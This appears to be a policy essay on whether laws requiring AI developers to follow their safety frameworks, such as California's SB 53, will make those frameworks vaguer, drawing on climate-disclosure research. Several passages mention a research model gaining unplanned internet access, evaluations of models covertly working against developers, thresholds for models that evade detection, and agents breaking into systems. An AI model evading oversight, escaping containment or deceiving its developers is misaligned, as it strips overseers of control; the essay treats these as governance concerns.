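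In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level, since a model that can break into well-defended systems may be dangerous before any customer uses it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. That is a substantial expense, so this response was not cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense.

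The following month, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that a system is acceptably safe. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", which left open when the company would have to produce one.

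OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is considerably more concrete. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. If staff order a halt, a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before staff use it and again before public release.

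Outsiders with access to OpenAI's systems could check several of these claims, and some will soon have that access. OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they may see source code, training data and unfinished models where their work requires it. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

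OpenAI announced these practices on its website. In September it was still working on a framework to codify them. Until a practice is in the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI can probably abandon it without breaching the duty to adhere to that framework, although it could not lawfully mislead people by claiming to still follow the practice.

### Six commitments as an illustration

The climate studies count a commitment as specific if it gives outsiders something definite to check, and this test also works for AI frameworks. The table shows the results of applying it by hand to five commitments from Anthropic's current policy and one from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. These six were chosen to illustrate the difference between specific and vague commitments, so they cannot show how specific either framework is as a whole.

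| Commitment | Developer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | Specific | Sets an interval |
| Share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Anthropic | Specific | Gives a number |
| Keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Anthropic | Specific | Names a baseline |
| "Regularly" review how it implements the policy | Anthropic | Not specific | Gives no interval |
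| "Strongly consider" a pause to improve safety in cases the policy does not cover | Anthropic | Not specific | Almost any decision would satisfy it |
| Update the framework "as our processes and regulatory requirements change" | OpenAI | Not specific | Gives no date or test |

The three specific commitments differ in how easily anyone can check them. The public can see whether Anthropic has published a report on time. An outsider would need help from someone inside the company to find out whether 200 employees received the full version. The third commitment concerns filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It sets a baseline, but only someone who can test both the old and the new filters can compare them.

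In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal in its Roadmap to become, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a baseline, but Anthropic built the system, ran the bounties and judged the result itself.

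## Whether the climate record predicts vaguer AI safety frameworks

Some researchers see climate disclosure as a success that AI companies should repeat. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe how companies first reported climate risk in inconsistent formats, outside groups measured what they had written, the TCFD supplied a common template, and governments then made reporting compulsory. They argue that mandates changed companies' behaviour and that AI risk disclosure is at the start of the same path. Their evidence for the change in behaviour is the 8 percent emissions cut after the British rule of 2013, but that rule required a single number, and the cut lasted only about two years. AI framework laws require developers to write a text and follow it. Narrative climate reports may therefore be a better guide, and they suggest a gloomier forecast:

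1. Climate disclosure became more generic after companies endorsed the TCFD and after mandates took effect.
2. The endorsement or the mandate caused the change.
3. It did so because companies chose their own content, specific statements exposed them to legal risk, and outsiders could rarely check what they wrote.
4. AI framework laws share these features.
5. Nothing in the AI case offsets them.

If all five premises are true, adherence duties will make frontier safety frameworks vaguer. If any of them is false, frameworks may still become vaguer, but the climate record would not be a reason to expect it.

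### How much vaguer climate reports became

Climate reports became at most slightly vaguer, and not everywhere. Out of every 100 commitments, TCFD supporters made as many as four more vague ones than similar companies, and so did the largest eurozone companies once the CSRD applied. In New Zealand, a mandate led companies to cover far more of the required items.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) split developers' frameworks into separate commitments, and most of the older versions contained between 33 and 73. If an adherence duty had exactly the eurozone effect, the number of vague commitments in a typical framework would rise by one to three.

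One commitment in an AI safety framework may matter more than all the others. A framework that no longer defines the capability at which the developer must act has lost most of its value, while another vague sentence about recycling hardly makes a climate report less useful. That is a good reason to worry about AI frameworks, but it doesn't come from the climate studies, which counted every commitment equally.

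Among AI companies, the closest equivalent to supporting the TCFD is taking part in the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary reporting scheme that began in February 2025. In its first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, and reviewers found the answers high-level and hard to compare or verify, according to Saeri and colleagues. This is consistent with the prediction that AI safety frameworks will become vaguer, although a single round cannot show a change over time. A second version replaces the open questions with structured ones, but a company can still complete it without naming the AI risks it faces.

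### Whether the rules caused it

Nobody has shown that endorsement or a mandate made commitments vaguer. Companies chose whether to endorse the TCFD, and the eurozone study had no control group. The best evidence that a narrative mandate changed reports comes from New Zealand, where reports became markedly fuller in the first compulsory year.

Legislators may reasonably act on a plausible risk when they can't wait for a controlled study. But anyone who accepts the eurozone's before-and-after comparison should also accept a similar comparison of AI frameworks. Zhu's comparison, discussed below, gives no sign that developers have weakened their promises more often since California's law took effect.

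### Why a company would choose vague wording

Of the three causes in premise 3, companies' freedom to choose what they disclose has the best support. TCFD supporters added text on governance that almost any company could write, while the British emissions rule did not let companies choose what to report. AI companies seem to be selective too. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including several that develop general-purpose AI. Among those developers, 85 percent acknowledged that AI could discriminate, but only 15 percent that it could be misaligned. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed.

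The evidence on legal exposure gives weaker support to the prediction that AI safety frameworks will become vaguer. American companies that feared lawsuits shifted from disclosing past emissions towards setting distant targets, which can still include a number and a date. An AI developer might similarly publish a precise goal for 2030 but stop reporting its recent test results in detail.

Legal exposure also does less to discourage specific promises when outsiders rarely check them, because a broken promise is dangerous to a company only if somebody can discover it. Many companies took little risk in setting precise emissions targets for 2020, and the media covered only three of the 88 open failures.

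Rare checking leads to vague wording only if readers also give little credit for precision. In that case, a company gains almost nothing from a specific promise, so even a small legal risk is enough to deter it from making one. This version of premise 3 is more plausible, but it makes the forecast depend on how much AI developers gain from being specific.

### Where climate rules and AI framework laws differ

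| | Climate reports | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the threshold | The company judges what is material, but a common standard defines emissions | The developer sets its own capability thresholds, although California defines catastrophic risk |
| What the company measures | Gas already emitted, and estimates of future losses | What a model can do, and how well safeguards would hold |
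| Who verifies it | Auditors or official verifiers for some emissions figures, few people for the prose | Mostly the developer and evaluators it chooses, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| How many companies | Thousands | Twelve |
| Who reads the text | Mainly investors and rating agencies | Regulators, researchers, rivals, journalists and the developer's own staff |
| What the law makes compulsory | Usually the report | The report, and conduct that matches it |

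AI developers have at least as much freedom over what they put in their safety frameworks as companies have over their climate reports. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards. It found that the frameworks often leave implicit what the developer means by risk, why it chose its thresholds and how test results relate to the likelihood and severity of harm.

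Vagueness is harder to fix in AI frameworks because they lack a common unit. A climate regulator can ask for tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI regulators have no equivalent. In its legal framework, OpenAI describes one level of risk as a model that can "reliably evade detection" across various evaluation methods. It calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory, and decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment". Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons is more definite, because it compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools.

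The order of events also differs. Most climate mandates came after the TCFD had published a common template, whereas California required developers to follow their frameworks before they had agreed on what a framework should contain. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft template for companies' financial and other public reports, uses four headings that nearly match the TCFD's: governance; strategy; impact, risk and opportunity management; and metrics and targets. The template may make AI reports easier to compare, but companies could again write mostly about governance.

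Vague wording is easier to notice in AI safety frameworks than in climate reports because there are few AI developers. Zhu could trace 710 commitments from one version to the next, and Stelling and colleagues could score all twelve frameworks on each of their 65 criteria. Thousands of climate reports are too many for people to read that closely. But a small group can also lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues note that several developers measure the risk from their models relative to competitors' models, so if one company weakens its safeguards, others may use that to justify weakening theirs.

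The largest difference is the adherence duty. A developer that ignores its framework may have broken the law, whereas a company that misses an emissions target has usually not broken the rule that made it publish a climate report. The duty makes specific wording riskier, which is the premise of the gloomy forecast. But it also means that the developer's promises are no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because they are binding and breaking them can lead to a fine. Readers have more reason to believe such promises, so a careful developer may have more to gain from making them.

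The promise binds the developer only until it revises the framework. A developer that expects to miss a deadline in June can delete the deadline in March and publish its reasons. The duty therefore mainly catches developers that break a promise unexpectedly or carelessly. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly on the ground that developers could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly". This benefit is more modest but more realistic than preventing developers from abandoning the commitments at all.

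### What a broken promise would cost

Suppose a developer is considering a specific promise and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of breaking it. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most:

**0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000**

The adherence duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so an expected fine of $100,000 is less than 0.02 percent of revenue. If the state discovers only one in four breaches, the expected fine falls to $25,000. For a framework with twenty such promises, the expected fine would be $2 million if the state discovered every breach and a court counted each one separately, still less than 0.4 percent of revenue.

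California legislators lowered the maximum fine from $10 million while they were considering the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Illinois has passed a similar law with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

A fine of this size also does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A careful developer with a 1 percent chance of breaking the promise expects to pay $10,000, and a careless one with a 50 percent chance expects to pay $500,000. If the promise helps win a contract worth $50 million, both will make it.

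Lost trust and other lawsuits could cost far more than the fine. Suppose one breach in ten leads to a scandal or lawsuit that costs the developer $500 million. This adds 0.10 × 0.10 × $500 million, or $5 million, to the promise's expected cost, which is fifty times the expected fine. These numbers are invented, but the expected fine would still be smaller if the scandal or lawsuit were ten times less likely.

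California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a developer can face such costs. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI could lose much more than the amount of one SB 53 fine, but the court has not yet decided whether it acted unlawfully.

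Private parties have fewer options. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But shareholders and customers would have to sue under another law, such as the securities laws used in the American climate suits.

Much of this exposure would exist without an adherence duty. A state can call a promise deceptive whether the developer made it in its legal framework, a voluntary policy or a blog post. The duty adds the fine and might make the state's case easier, since the state may not have to show that the promise misled anyone. If the duty adds little to the total cost of making a specific promise, it should not make frameworks much vaguer.

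Even a small drawback to making specific promises could be enough to make AI safety frameworks vaguer, because a lawyer can easily replace a number with "as appropriate". This is plausible if nobody rewards specific promises, but less so if regulators, customers and employees trust them more, because AI developers depend heavily on the trust of all three groups.

### Whether other safeguards offset the pressure

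AI laws also provide for incident reports, whistleblower protection and, in some places, outside review. Most of these help people discover that a developer has broken a promise, which makes specific promises more informative but also riskier to make. To reduce vagueness, a safeguard would have to penalize vague wording or treat developers leniently when they admit a breach.

California's emergency services office receives AI incident reports, but they are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, and the fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone may not count as an incident. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for this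 kind of behaviour during training or testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers evidently don't resist every new duty, though OpenAI may also want its rivals to take on burdens it has already accepted.

Whistleblowers can reveal broken promises that no outsider could see. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But even a well-protected employee needs a definite promise to point to. An employee who knows that only 50 staff received a report can show that the company broke a promise to send it to 200, but would have much less to report if the company had only promised to share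 it "widely".

Illinois has gone further by becoming the first American state to require annual audits, which begin in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. The Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer can therefore make its audit easier by promising less. An auditor might embarrass the developer by reporting that a promise is too vague to test, but the developer might prefer that to a failed audit.

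Leniency for developers that admit breaches is more promising. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" for a company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The company could receive a lower penalty or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. An 80 percent reduction would cut the expected fine in the earlier example from $100,000 to $20,000. The fine is a small part of the total cost, so a safe harbor would also need to cover other lawsuits to have much effect on how developers word their frameworks.

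The EU's code addresses vagueness more directly by setting criteria for what a framework must contain. Independent groups also put some pressure on developers. Stelling and colleagues mark down tentative wording, and the Midas Project publicises apparent breaches. But the only penalty for a low score is some damage to the developer's reputation, and nobody has shown that such scores have led developers to write more precisely.

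Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* similarly complains that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". The attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, in October 2026, and filed the lawsuit in November. But the investigation followed a breach that OpenAI had announced itself, according to the Associated Press and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state would find it much harder to discover a broken promise that had caused no incident.

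### How developers have changed their frameworks

Zhu's study comes closest to testing the forecast directly. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and recorded what happened to each commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible for it, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. The table divides the changes at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

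| | New version published before 2026 | New version published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Existing commitments strengthened | 31 | 45 |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | 78% | 72% |

Developers were therefore already weakening their frameworks before the law took effect, and the share of changes that weakened them then fell slightly. The fall could easily be chance. Even if each change were independent of the others, the figures would fit anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Developers may also have adjusted early, as British companies seem to have done before their climate mandate. Zhu draws no conclusion about the law's effect.

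New commitments became more common in 2026, although Meta's revision alone accounts for 57 of the 121. This looks more like New Zealand, where companies covered more items, than like developers saying less. But Zhu did not measure how specific the new commitments were, so developers may have diluted their frameworks with vague ones.

A commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. The new promise is weaker, but outsiders can check it just as well. Other revisions removed details that outsiders could check. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give the example of progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, but the 2025 version mentions only substantial acceleration from historical rates. Zhu found repeated cases of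 thresholds losing numbers this way, but did not count them.

Zhu traced Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but the adherence duty may apply only to the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website where it publishes them. Outsiders can read its list of changes but can't compare the old wording with the new, which would best test the forecast.

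Zhu also tested whether developers weaken their promises quietly. Developers published an account of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Readers relying only on these accounts could not have fully identified 64 percent of the material changes, though the accounts mentioned the type of commitment affected for about half of these. The share that readers could not fully identify was higher for weakened commitments (70 percent) than for strengthened ones (52 percent). The overall share was 60 percent before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent afterwards, so there is no sign yet that the duty to justify changes has made developers explain them more fully.

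Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had become weaker, but less closely on whether developers had announced the changes. The finding about unannounced changes is therefore less certain than the finding that most changes weakened a commitment.

### Competition and other causes of weaker promises

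If competition is the main cause, developers should weaken the promises that would put them at the greatest disadvantage to rivals. Several have done so. Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic made pauses depend on what competitors do, but in the same revision it promised risk reports at fixed intervals. A company that was mainly afraid of making specific commitments would probably not have added that promise.

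Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's explanation that it could not bind itself alone while competitors carried on, a reason unrelated to fines. Competition can also strengthen promises, since Anthropic now commits to making a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Companies may also remove numbers from their thresholds because nobody can measure the quantities well. Anthropic's dispute with METR over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress shows how awkward a precise threshold becomes when the estimate is close to it. Google DeepMind may have dropped its own reference to a doubling for the same reason. But a company trying to limit its legal risk would have made the same edit, and Google DeepMind gave no reason for it in its announcement, which described the definitions only as "sharpened".

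Laws can also weaken a promise by setting a lower standard. Both SB 53 and the EU's code require only a yearly review, and Microsoft seems to have adopted that minimum, saying it was adjusting the timing of its reviews "to align with regulatory obligations".

A change by xAI looks more like the boilerplate in climate reports. Its framework used to require a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a named test. In June 2026 xAI replaced this limit with unspecified criteria for accepting "systemic risk", a term from EU law that OpenAI's legal framework also uses. The change replaced a number with regulatory vocabulary, as the gloomy forecast predicts. The old limit was weak, though, since a model could lie in 49 percent of its answers and still pass.

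The best way to separate these causes is to compare a developer's legal framework with its voluntary policy. Competition and poor measurement should affect both documents, while fear of the adherence duty should mainly affect the legal one. In one small example, Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026, then changed the legal framework on 24 July to match. The voluntary policy changed first, so the adherence duty is unlikely to have been the main reason.
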